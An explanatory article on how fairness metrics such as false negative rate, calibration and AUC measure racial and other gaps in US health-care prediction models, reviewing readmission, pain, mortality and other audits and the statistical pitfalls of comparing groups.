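# Racial gaps in fairness metrics for health-care prediction models

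## How fairness metrics compare groups of patients

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use prediction models to decide which patients get a nurse's phone call, an extra test or a place in a care program. A prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome, such as an unplanned return to hospital. Researchers use fairness metrics to check whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. A fairness metric is a number that compares the model's results in one group with its results in another, and the difference between the groups is called the gap.

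Researchers examine race more than any other attribute. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 studies, of which 261 examined race or ethnicity, 241 sex or gender, and 141 age. Many audits find racial gaps, but researchers disagree about the causes. Most of the evidence on race comes from the United States and may not apply to countries with different insurance systems and racial categories.

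### From a patient's record to a flag

Hospital readmission is a good example because the outcome is easy to define and affects hospitals' income. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public insurance for older Americans, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* page, the program started in October 2012 and counts unplanned returns within 30 days of discharge, to the same hospital or another, whatever the diagnosis. Hospitals therefore want to know how likely a patient is to return before they discharge that patient.

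*Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* (van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues, 2010) presented the widely used LACE index as a way to find patients who might benefit from more intensive care after discharge. The name stands for the index's four inputs, listed in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)*: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits in the previous six months. Each input earns points. A patient who arrived as an emergency (3 points), stayed five days (4), scored 2 on the comorbidity scale (2) and had made two emergency visits (2) has a total of 11. The usual threshold is 10, so this patient is flagged. The hospital then decides what to do. The review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* lists an outpatient visit within seven days, home visits by a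 nurse, phone calls about symptoms and remote monitoring.

In the notation of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), a more elaborate model also gives a patient with recorded features x a score s(x), which approximates the patient's true risk r(x). The decision rule flags the patient if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold that people choose. A lower threshold flags more of the patients who will come back but also sends nurses to more patients who would have stayed well, so any metric that counts flags changes with t.

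The label, the recorded outcome that the model predicts and auditors judge it against, is also a choice. A readmission is a use of hospital care, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) points out that using care differs from needing it.

### The metrics on a table of 1,000 patients

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied LACE to 1.9 million discharges in Maryland. About 11.3% were followed by an unplanned readmission, and LACE flagged 14.5%. The table scales these results down to 1,000 patients. Its bottom two rows match the published rates, but the predicted risks and the split of unflagged patients into two rows are invented for the example.

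| Predicted risk | Flag | Patients | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| 15% | No | 355 | 53 | 302 |
| 24% | Yes | 145 | 35 | 110 |
| All | | 1,000 | 113 | 887 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have the outcome, here 113 in 1,000. The selection rate is the share whom the model flags, here 145 in 1,000, or 14.5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who came back but were not flagged, out of all who came back. LACE missed 25 + 53 = 78 of these 113 patients, or 69%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among patients who did not come back, here 110 of 887, or 12.4%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who came back, here 35 of 145, or 24%.

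An FNR of 69% is poor, and Wang and colleagues concede that error rates of this size may deter hospitals from using such scores.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn patient who came back has a higher score than a randomly drawn patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 113 × 887 = 100,231 such pairs. The patient who came back has the higher score in 35 × 777 + 53 × 475 = 52,370 of them, and the two patients tie in 31,731. The AUC is therefore (52,370 + 15,865.5) / 100,231, or 0.68, the same figure that Wang and colleagues report for LACE in Maryland.

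Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of 500 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 25 came back (5.0%), as did 53 of 355 with a predicted risk of 15% (14.9%) and 35 of 145 with a predicted risk of 24% (24.1%). This model is well calibrated. Halving every prediction would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model would understate everyone's risk by half. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends comparing AUC between groups only alongside a measure of calibration.

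Their review also covers net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error against each other. It equals true positives minus w times false positives, where w is the odds at the risk threshold. If a hospital flags patients whose risk is 20% or higher, w = 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so it will accept four needless flags for one useful flag. With the table's 35 true positives and 110 false positives per 1,000 patients, net benefit is 35 − 110/4 = 7.5 per 1,000.

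### Criteria for equal treatment

A fairness criterion demands that some metric be equal across groups. Write A for the patient's group, Y = 1 for having the outcome, Ŷ = 1 for a flag and S for the predicted risk. For any two groups a and b:

- Demographic parity (equal selection rates): P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)
- Equal opportunity (equal FNR): P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)
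- Equalized odds (equal FNR and equal FPR): P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1
- Equal calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every s

The last formula requires only that patients with a given score s have the same risk in both groups. A stricter version also requires this risk to equal s.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as alternatives to demographic parity, which they criticized for two reasons. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing creditworthy applicants in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. A perfect predictor would also violate demographic parity whenever base rates differ. In Maryland, 12.8% of Black patients' discharges and 11.1% of White patients'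 discharges ended in an unplanned return, so a model that correctly predicted every outcome would select the two groups at different rates. Matos and colleagues highlight one advantage of demographic parity, which is that its formula doesn't include the outcome, Y. An auditor who distrusts the recorded outcomes can still compute it, whereas an FNR is reliable only if those outcomes are.

What a gap means for patients depends on what the flag brings.

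| In one group, compared with another | If the flag brings help | If the flag brings a burden |
|---|---|---|
| FNR is higher | More patients who will have the outcome go without help | More patients who will have the outcome avoid the burden |
| FPR is higher | More help goes to patients who would have been fine | More patients bear the burden needlessly |
| Selection rate is higher | A larger share gets help | A larger share bears the burden |
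| Predicted risk is too low | Patients must be sicker than others to get help | Patients avoid a burden that others at equal risk bear |

Patients who get the readmission flag receive help, so Wang and colleagues worry more about the false negative rate than the false positive rate. They see false negatives as missed chances to intervene, and think false positives may waste resources. False positives matter more when a high score leads a doctor to refuse a painkiller, because wrongly flagged patients suffer needlessly. For other flags, an auditor needs both error rates. A biopsy referral, for example, helps patients who have cancer and harms those who don't. Equalized odds covers both rates, but Matos and colleagues advise against merging them into a single number, because readers then can't tell which rate differs between groups.

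Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in the literature. Fewer than a third were made for health care, and only one, a version of net benefit, measures clinical usefulness. More than half depend on a threshold, which developers may have set without a clinical reason.

### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

A model generally can't satisfy all of these metrics at once, as a dispute about criminal justice illustrates. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The vendor and other critics replied that the score was equally calibrated and had equal PPV for both groups. The two sides had computed different metrics from the same data, and both sets of figures were correct.

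Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable. Take a group with base rate p. Let y be the average predicted risk of the patients who have the outcome, and x the average predicted risk of those who do not. If predicted risk matches observed risk throughout the group, the average prediction over the whole group equals p:

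(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p)

Suppose that x and y are the same in two groups, which is the counterpart, for scores, of equal FPR and equal FNR. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Such a model gives 100% to everyone who will have the outcome and 0% to everyone else. A model therefore cannot meet all the conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting them all only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

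In the table, the average predicted risk is 15.6% for patients who returned (y) and 10.8% for those who did not (x). A second group of 1,000 patients with these averages but a base rate of 20% would have about 118 predicted returns (200 × 0.156 + 800 × 0.108) and 200 actual ones, so the model would be badly calibrated for that group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for flags, using an identity that holds for any model at any threshold:

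FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. With a PPV of 24% and an FNR of 69%, base rates of 10% and 20% give FPRs of about 11% and 25%. The Maryland base rates of 11.1% and 12.8% are much closer together and give FPRs of about 12% and 14%. The difference is often small, so a large FPR gap between groups with similar base rates must have some further cause.

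Chouldechova explains that equal PPV differs from equal calibration. If flagged patients in one group cluster just above the threshold while those in another have much higher risks, the PPVs differ even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. A calibrated score can therefore have equal FNR and equal FPR at one particular threshold, but not at every threshold, since x and y would then be equal too. The proofs do not show which criterion is best, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, so unequal error rates alone do not show a defect.

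### How US health records classify race

Every metric in a racial audit depends on the race listed in each patient's record. This is usually entered at registration, when the patient picks from a list or a clerk fills in the answer. The federal Office of Management and Budget sets the standard categories. Its 1997 version had five races (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and White) and a separate question on Hispanic or Latino ethnicity. A 2024 revision merged the two questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category.

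Categories for race and ethnicity get coarser between hospital registration and the audit. Wang and colleagues took their data from the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project, a federal collection of state hospital databases, which converts the hospitals' entries into a single standard variable for race and ethnicity. The study then sorted patients into White, Black and other. The "other" group held 10% of Maryland's discharges and 18% of Florida's. Liu and colleagues had to count race and ethnicity together because so many papers used the terms imprecisely. Entries can also be missing or wrong, which affects the size of the gaps that audits find.

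Wang and colleagues describe race in these records as "a social classification rather than the driver of the observed differences". For example, the 1997 federal definitions classified a patient with Lebanese parents as White, while the 2024 definitions classify the same patient as Middle Eastern or North African. The category still matters to health because people who share it often share neighborhoods, insurance and hospitals, and are often treated alike by other people. A difference between Black and White patients in FNR or calibration may reflect any of these factors and is not by itself evidence of a biological difference.

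### Three explanations of a gap

Researchers explain a racial gap in a metric in three ways, and more than one can apply to the same model. The model may serve some patients worse because of its inputs, training data or design. The records may misstate how ill patients are, for instance when the cost of care is used as a measure of need. The groups may also differ in real risk, in which case even an accurate model will have unequal error rates.

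## What audits find for race, income, sex, age and insurance

The best evidence on how racial gaps compare with other gaps comes from audits that compute several gaps for one model on the same patients. An audit of race alone would miss that a model whose FNR differs by 0.10 between Black and White patients may also have an FNR gap of 0.30 between young and old patients. Comparing one model's racial gap with another's age gap doesn't help much, because the two models predict different outcomes and use different thresholds.

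### Readmission models in Maryland and Florida

Wang and colleagues tested LACE and two other readmission models on 1.9 million adult discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida, all from 2016 to 2019. The second model, the HOSPITAL score, also adds up points. The state databases contain no laboratory results, so the researchers dropped two of the score's inputs, low hemoglobin and low sodium at discharge, and adjusted the scoring. The third model, the formula behind CMS's own measure of hospital readmissions, uses the patient's age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions. The researchers applied this formula only to patients whom CMS classes as "medicine" cases, once with the published coefficients and once with coefficients refitted on half of these discharges.

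LACE and the HOSPITAL score come with thresholds. For the CMS formula, the researchers chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR). At this low threshold, the formula with its published coefficients flagged around half of the Maryland discharges, so it missed far fewer readmissions than LACE but raised many more false alarms.

The researchers compared Black patients with White patients, and patients from the poorest quarter of zip codes with everyone else. The smallest of these groups, Black patients in Maryland, had 626,280 discharges.

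| Model | State | FNR gap by race | FNR gap by income | FPR gap by race | FPR gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| LACE | Florida | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| HOSPITAL (modified) | Maryland | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| HOSPITAL (modified) | Florida | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CMS, published | Maryland | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CMS, published | Florida | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
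| CMS, refitted | Maryland | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CMS, refitted | Florida | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In every row, White patients had a higher FNR than Black patients, and higher-income patients had a higher FNR than low-income patients. Black and low-income patients had higher FPRs.

The gap in false-negative rate (FNR) was always larger by race than by income, ranging from 0.05 to 0.18 for race and from 0.03 to 0.07 for income. In Florida, for example, LACE missed 71 of every 100 readmissions among White patients and 60 of every 100 among Black patients. Refitting the CMS formula on local data cut the racial gap in FNR by 0.05 in both states and raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Maryland and from 0.65 to 0.69 in Florida.

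The results are less clear on other metrics. The racial gap in FPR was larger than the income gap in six of the eight comparisons, equal in one and smaller in one. For the overall share of wrong predictions, the racial gap was larger in four comparisons, smaller in two and equal in two. Black patients were no worse off by AUC. The refitted CMS formula had an AUC of 0.74 for both racial groups in Maryland, and in Florida its AUC was higher for Black patients (0.72) than for White patients (0.68).

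A group that gets more flags often has both a lower FNR and a higher FPR. In Maryland, LACE flagged 18.6% of Black patients' discharges and 12.9% of White patients', a ratio of 1.44, while the ratio of their readmission rates was only 1.15. LACE therefore flagged a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, both among those who were readmitted and among those who weren't. Since this flag brings help, White patients were worse off on FNR.

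The paper's P value of .41 for LACE's FNR gap of 0.10 in Maryland looks wrong. A value that high would mean that chance alone could easily produce such a gap. But the comparison covers about 195,000 readmissions, and the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.002, about one-fiftieth of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the study measures race and income differently. It takes race from each patient's record, but for income it uses the median for the patient's zip code, which includes both richer and poorer households. This probably makes the income gap look smaller than it is.

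The gaps also varied from hospital to hospital, especially in Florida. Wang and colleagues grouped hospitals by their share of Black patients and found that the racial gaps shrank toward zero as this share rose. In Maryland, the change was clearest at hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. At such hospitals in Florida, the gaps for LACE and the HOSPITAL score reversed. A hospital that adopts one of these models can't assume that the statewide gap applies to its own patients. A small gap also doesn't mean that care is good, since patients of both races were readmitted more often than average at Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black.

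Wang and colleagues warn against taking any of these gaps at face value. Black and low-income patients had more chronic illness, longer stays and more readmissions. Someone who took the error rates literally would still conclude that hospitals waste effort on these patients, because their FPRs are higher, and should do more for White and wealthier patients, because the models miss their readmissions most often. They suspect that some of the "false positives" needed hospital care and didn't get it, and that White and wealthier patients sometimes returned when their risk was low, but their data can't confirm either idea. They recommend fairness metrics as a routine check that can prompt further investigation, and advise against using them alone to decide who gets help.

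### Gaps for one racial group but not another

The racial gap an audit finds can depend heavily on which groups it compares. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, used 173,856 emergency department visits to train and test a model that predicts waits of 30 minutes or longer. They audited it by race and ethnicity, sex and insurance. They focused on the FNR but also reported several metrics that compare groups, including the equalized odds difference, which in their results is close to the sum of the FNR and FPR gaps. It was 0.22 between Hispanic and White patients, 0.13 between insured and uninsured patients, 0.12 between men and women, and 0.00 between Black and White patients. If the only racial comparison had been between Black and White patients, the audit would have found no racial gap on this metric,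 and the largest gap would have been by insurance.

The model missed 15% of long waits among Hispanic patients and 24% among both White and Black patients. Its false positive rate was 38% for Hispanic patients, 25% for White patients and 26% for Black patients. The authors care more about the missed waits. They give the example of a patient with appendicitis whose surgery and antibiotics are delayed because the model wrongly predicted a short wait. By that standard, White and Black patients were worse off. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, because even the smallest racial group, White patients, had 53,337 visits.

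As in the readmission study, the group with the highest base rate got the most flags. Hispanic patients had long waits in 54% of visits, compared with 44% for White and 47% for Black patients. The ethnicity input itself seems to have had little effect. When Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues changed only that input, from "Hispanic" to "White", the overall FNR and FPR stayed at 0.21 and 0.29. The gap probably came from other inputs that differ between the groups.

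Audits can also find a gap in the "other" race category. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) describes work by Lucas and colleagues on four models that predict readmission after colorectal cancer surgery, tested on 112,077 patients. AUC, FNR and FPR differed between racial groups in every model. Lucas and colleagues then applied the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment law under which the ratio of two groups' selection rates should lie between about 0.80 and 1.25. Black and White patients passed, and only the "other" group failed. That group made up less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly, so it's hard to say who was worse off.

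Merging racial and ethnic groups can also hide differences between them. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* tests a model that predicts when people will return to drinking. Its AUC was 0.131 lower for participants who were non-White or Hispanic than for non-Hispanic White participants, and 0.043 lower for women than for men. The racial gap is three times the sex gap, but only 20 of the 151 participants were non-White or Hispanic. The 95% credible interval for the racial gap runs from 0.057 to 0.222, so the true gap could be only a little larger than the sex gap or about five times as large. A group of 20 is also too small to split further, so the study could not detect a difference like the one between Black and Hispanic patients in the emergency department.

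### Larger gaps by age, insurance or sex

Race ranks fourth in the audit that covers the most attributes. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) studied 14,263 patients who had orthopedic surgery at a University of Florida hospital. Their model predicts who will have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery. A doctor could use the prediction to plan a nerve block before the operation, so patients the model misses may miss out on better pain relief.

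The authors published each group's metrics as ratios to a reference group. The table converts these ratios into differences between the highest and lowest groups.

| Attribute | Group with highest FNR | FNR gap | Group with highest FPR | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 or older | 0.48 | 40 or younger | 0.71 |
| Insurance | Medicare | 0.36 | Medicaid, other or self-pay | 0.63 |
| Neighborhood deprivation | Least deprived third | 0.22 | Most deprived third | 0.30 |
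| Race | White | 0.10 | Non-White | 0.18 |
| Language | Non-English speakers | 0.07 | English speakers | 0.08 |
| Health literacy | Limited | 0.02 | Adequate | 0.07 |
| Sex | Female | 0.02 | Female | 0.03 |

The model predicted high pain for every patient aged 40 or younger, so it missed none of those who had high pain and wrongly flagged all of those who didn't. Among patients aged 65 or older, it missed nearly half of those with high pain. The base rate of high pain was 81% in the youngest group and 46% in the oldest. The insurance gap partly reflects the age gap, because most people on Medicare are 65 or older.

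Davoudi and colleagues counted a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.25 as bias. By this rule, they found racial bias only in the false positive rate, but they found age bias on all five of their metrics, and insurance and neighborhood bias on three each. The racial comparison included 2,434 non-White patients, so a tiny sample doesn't explain its smaller gap. The language result is less certain because only 229 patients didn't speak English.

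The researchers then tried to shrink the gaps by giving some patients more weight in training. Weighting by neighborhood reduced the neighborhood gap but widened the racial gap. Weighting by language created a gap where they had found none. A hospital that corrects a model for one attribute therefore needs to recheck the others.

In intensive care, the attribute with the largest gap depends on the metric. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses data from the first six hours of a patient's stay to predict death in hospital within 30 days. They tested it on 9,806 patients from one US hospital. Age had the largest gap in AUC, 0.10, with 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or older. Across racial groups, AUC ranged from 0.878 for Hispanic patients to 0.914 for patients of other or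 unknown race, a gap of 0.04. It was slightly higher for Black patients (0.906) than for White patients (0.888). Men and women differed by 0.01.

The groups rank differently on calibration. The model overstated Black patients' risk of death by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and 7.7% of them died. It understated the risk for patients of other or unknown race by 3.0 points, and 16.7% of them died. No age group was off by more than half a point. If doctors applied one threshold to everyone, they would tend to flag Black patients at a lower actual risk than other patients. There were 895 Black patients but only 272 Asian patients, the smallest racial group. About 33 of the Asian patients died, so the results for them are much less certain.

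*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports age and race gaps that are closer in size. The AUC was 0.86 for patients aged 50 to 64 and 0.82 for older patients, 0.85 for White patients and 0.82 for Black patients, and 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. Predictions were less accurate for both older patients and Black patients, but the age gap was only 0.01 larger than the race gap, which is too small a difference to support a ranking.

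Sex showed the largest gap in an HIV dataset, but this result is based on very few deaths. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) used records from a clinical trial of HIV drugs to predict death within a year. Each attribute's score was the sum of its FNR and FPR gaps, so the largest possible score was 2. Sex scored 0.457, age 0.260, a label for homosexual activity 0.165, drug use 0.145 and race 0.129. Women were worse off, with an FNR of 0.750 compared with 0.333 for men.

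The test data contained 412 participants and only 25 deaths. The published rates imply that 4 of those who died were women, and that the model missed 3 of them, along with 7 of the 21 men. If it had caught one more woman, the FNR for women would have dropped to 0.50 and the FNR gap between women and men would have shrunk from 0.42 to 0.17. The racial gap rests on the same 25 deaths, so its last place in the ranking means little. Alberola and colleagues treat the whole audit as a source of hypotheses.

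Some audits leave out race. Alberola and colleagues also ran one of these, testing a stroke model on 5,110 public records. Age scored 1.522 out of 2 and type of work scored 1.521. The two are closely linked because one of the work categories consists of children. The model flagged no one in that category and 62% of people aged 45 or older, so the worst-off patients were the few younger people who had strokes. The test data included 50 strokes. This result shows that age gaps can be huge, but not that they exceed racial gaps.

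Outside the United States, the data often limit the choice of attributes in other ways. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on Jordanian patients, compares the model's performance only by sex because the national records system holds neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status. The model missed 24% of women and 10% of men who had the outcome, but it wrongly flagged 20% of women and 51% of men who did not. Its AUC was 0.854 for women and 0.757 for men, a gap as wide as the age gap in the intensive-care model.

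These audits should give income more attention. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 scoping review, Juhn and colleagues tested asthma models on children grouped by socioeconomic status. Averaged over children with and without the outcome, the error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others.

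### Audits that found small racial gaps

Some models have similar error rates across racial groups. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will die within 180 days. The Mount Sinai Health System in New York planned to use it to prompt conversations about what patients want from their care. Among 43,274 patients in the test data, the FNR was 0.28 for Black patients, 0.29 for patients of other or unknown race, and 0.30 for White and Asian patients. The FPR ranged from 0.28 for White patients to 0.32 for Black patients.

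Asian patients were the smallest group analyzed, with 4,112 patients and 373 deaths. Ganta and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were fewer than 50. They decided in advance that ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 would count as no evidence of bias, and all comparisons fell within that range. Under a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, which they also tried, the ratios for Black and White patients would have failed on false positive rate and selection rate. The small gaps are reassuring, but whether the model counts as "fair" depends partly on the range chosen. The analysis covered only race, so the model may still have large gaps by age or insurance.

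The authors were willing to accept a small difference in FPR because an unneeded conversation about care does a patient little harm. But they worry that doctors who see many false alarms for one group may gradually start to ignore the model's warnings about that group.

Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, looked for racial gaps in models that detect transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease that doctors often diagnose years late. Black patients in the United States suffer most from these delays, so the researchers prioritized equal false-negative rates. They tested four models on heart-failure patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and dropped one because it did no better than guessing.

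| Model | FNR, Black | FNR, White | FPR, Black | FPR, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| EchoNet-LVH | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The Mayo score uses age, sex, blood pressure history and heart measurements, and the other two models read ultrasound videos. The authors report that all three met their criterion for equal opportunity. The FNR gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.05. But the criterion does not include FPR, which for EchoGo Amyloidosis was more than twice as high for Black patients, who would face more unnecessary follow-up tests. The disease was five times as common among the Black patients (20% against 4%), so even equal error rates would have given the two groups very different PPVs.

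The study had only 59 Black patients and fewer than 10 Hispanic patients with the disease, so its results for Hispanic patients are almost uninformative. The researchers also excluded 1,432 of 4,800 patients because the ultrasound models couldn't produce a usable score for them. If such failures are more common in one group, the FNRs understate that group's missed diagnoses. Three authors work for Ultromics, which makes EchoGo Amyloidosis.

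A model for patients who use cocaine or methamphetamine was almost equally well calibrated across race and sex. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that the number of predicted events matched the number observed among Black patients, White patients, women and men. The average distance between predicted and observed risk was slightly larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012). The AUC was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients (0.712 against 0.689), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

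Results can differ even among models with the same purpose. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* includes two studies of models that use medical records to find patients with social problems such as poverty. Gregory and colleagues found poor performance for non-White and Hispanic patients, while Grant and colleagues found no meaningful difference between racial groups.

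### What an audit costs a hospital

Auditing a model across several attributes takes staff time, and a hospital may not have enough patients for a clear answer. A Stanford team audited two models that predict death within about a year, to see whether doctors could use them to choose patients for conversations about end-of-life care. Instead of waiting a year for the outcomes, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care), and counted "no" as a positive outcome.

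One of the models, from the medical-records company Epic, flagged 27% of these high-risk patients in the cancer wards. It flagged only 2 of the 22 who were Hispanic with their race recorded as "other", and none of the 13 men in that group. This put them at a disadvantage, because a flag leads to a conversation that many seriously ill people never have. In primary care, at a lower threshold, the same model showed no clear racial gap but a wide age gap. It flagged 37% of high-risk patients overall but at most 10% of those in their sixties and seventies. The team found no differences by sex in any setting. Many of the other groups had fewer than ten patients for a given metric, too few to support a conclusion. The doctors' answers are also only opinions about who will die, so a low rate could reflect the doctors' mistakes as well as the model's.

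The audit took about 115 hours of staff time, averaged over the three parts of the health system involved, and eight to ten months from start to finish. Processing and analyzing the data took 48 hours. Asking doctors for their answers took 24 hours, and organizing a chocolate reward for those who replied took another 24. The doctors needed about nine hours to answer and record their replies. The team expected a second audit to take about 75 hours. They also surveyed ten of the people who would decide whether to use the models, and eight named poor demographic data as an obstacle to routine audits.

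### How often race had the largest gap

Nine of these audits compared race with at least one other attribute. Race had the largest gap in false negative rate in the readmission models. It also had the largest gap in the waiting-time model, but only for Hispanic patients. In the alcohol model, the racial gap was larger than the sex gap. Race did not have the largest gap in the postoperative-pain, HIV or pancreatic-cancer models. Which attribute had the largest gap depended on the metric in intensive care and on the clinic at Stanford. The model for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine was about equally well calibrated by race and by sex.

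These audits are not a systematic sample, so the count can't show how often the largest gap is by race among all health-care models. They use different metrics and thresholds, some include very few patients from minority groups, and hardly any measure income directly. Ahmed cites a broader review in which 67% of studies concluded that a model was racially biased, but that percentage doesn't show whether the same models had larger gaps by age, sex, income or insurance.

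## How counting and measurement can enlarge the race gap

The racial gap can appear to be the largest in an audit, or in a body of research, for reasons unrelated to how a model performs for different patients. Researchers look for racial gaps more often than for most others. They usually sort patients into more racial groups than sexes, and some of those groups are very small. They also tend to record each person's race but infer income from the neighborhood, which makes the income gap look smaller than it is. Other flaws in the data hide racial gaps, so better measurement won't always make the racial gap smaller relative to others.

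### Race gets the most audits

Among the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 261 examined race, slightly fewer examined sex, and 141 examined age, with socioeconomic status fourth. These differences affect how many gaps of each kind are published. If 40% of models had a large racial gap and 40% had a large age gap, these studies would find about 104 racial gaps and 56 age gaps. A reader who counted papers would wrongly conclude that racial gaps are almost twice as common. This can't explain much of a difference between race and sex, though, because researchers examine the two almost equally often.

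The choice of attribute depends partly on the available data. All 467 studies were retrospective, and 308 used only public datasets, so most authors could compare only the groups that someone else had recorded. Together, the eighteen studies that used CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, compared its patients by age, race, sex and skin tone, but not by income.

### More groups make a larger gap by chance

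The usual way to summarize the gap among several groups is to subtract the lowest value from the highest. Suppose that a model has a sensitivity (1 − FNR) of exactly 0.8 in every group, so the true gap is zero, and that the test data contain 50 patients per group who had the outcome. Each group's measured sensitivity will differ from 0.8 by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057. With two groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured values is about 1.13 standard errors, or 0.06. With five groups, it is about 2.33 standard errors, or 0.13.

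Real audits divide the same patients by sex and by race, so the attribute with more groups tends to have fewer patients in each, which widens its expected gap further. If 250 positive cases split evenly between two sexes, each group has 125 and the expected gap is 0.04. If the same cases split evenly among five racial groups, each has 50 and the expected gap is 0.13. In a model with no true gap by sex or race, the measured racial gap would typically be about three times as large as the sex gap.

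An auditor can avoid this by choosing one pair of groups in advance, such as Black and White patients, and keeping the sign of the difference. Chance is then as likely to lower the result as to raise it. The Maryland and Florida readmission study compared two groups by race and two by income, each with hundreds of thousands of discharges, so the number of groups can't explain why the race gap was larger there. In the audit of postoperative pain, race had two categories and neighborhood deprivation had three, so the number of categories would tend to enlarge the deprivation gap more than the race gap.

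Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the highest-minus-lowest gap. They simulated 5,000 people and split them evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups.

Their remedy uses the variance across groups, because chance affects it in a simple way:

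expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example above, the squared standard error is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, so an auditor should expect a variance of 0.0032 between groups even if the model works equally well for everyone. Subtracting 0.0032 from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance. The correction is the same for two groups as for five, as long as each has 50 positive cases. The corrected variance is therefore a fairer way to compare attributes with different numbers of groups.

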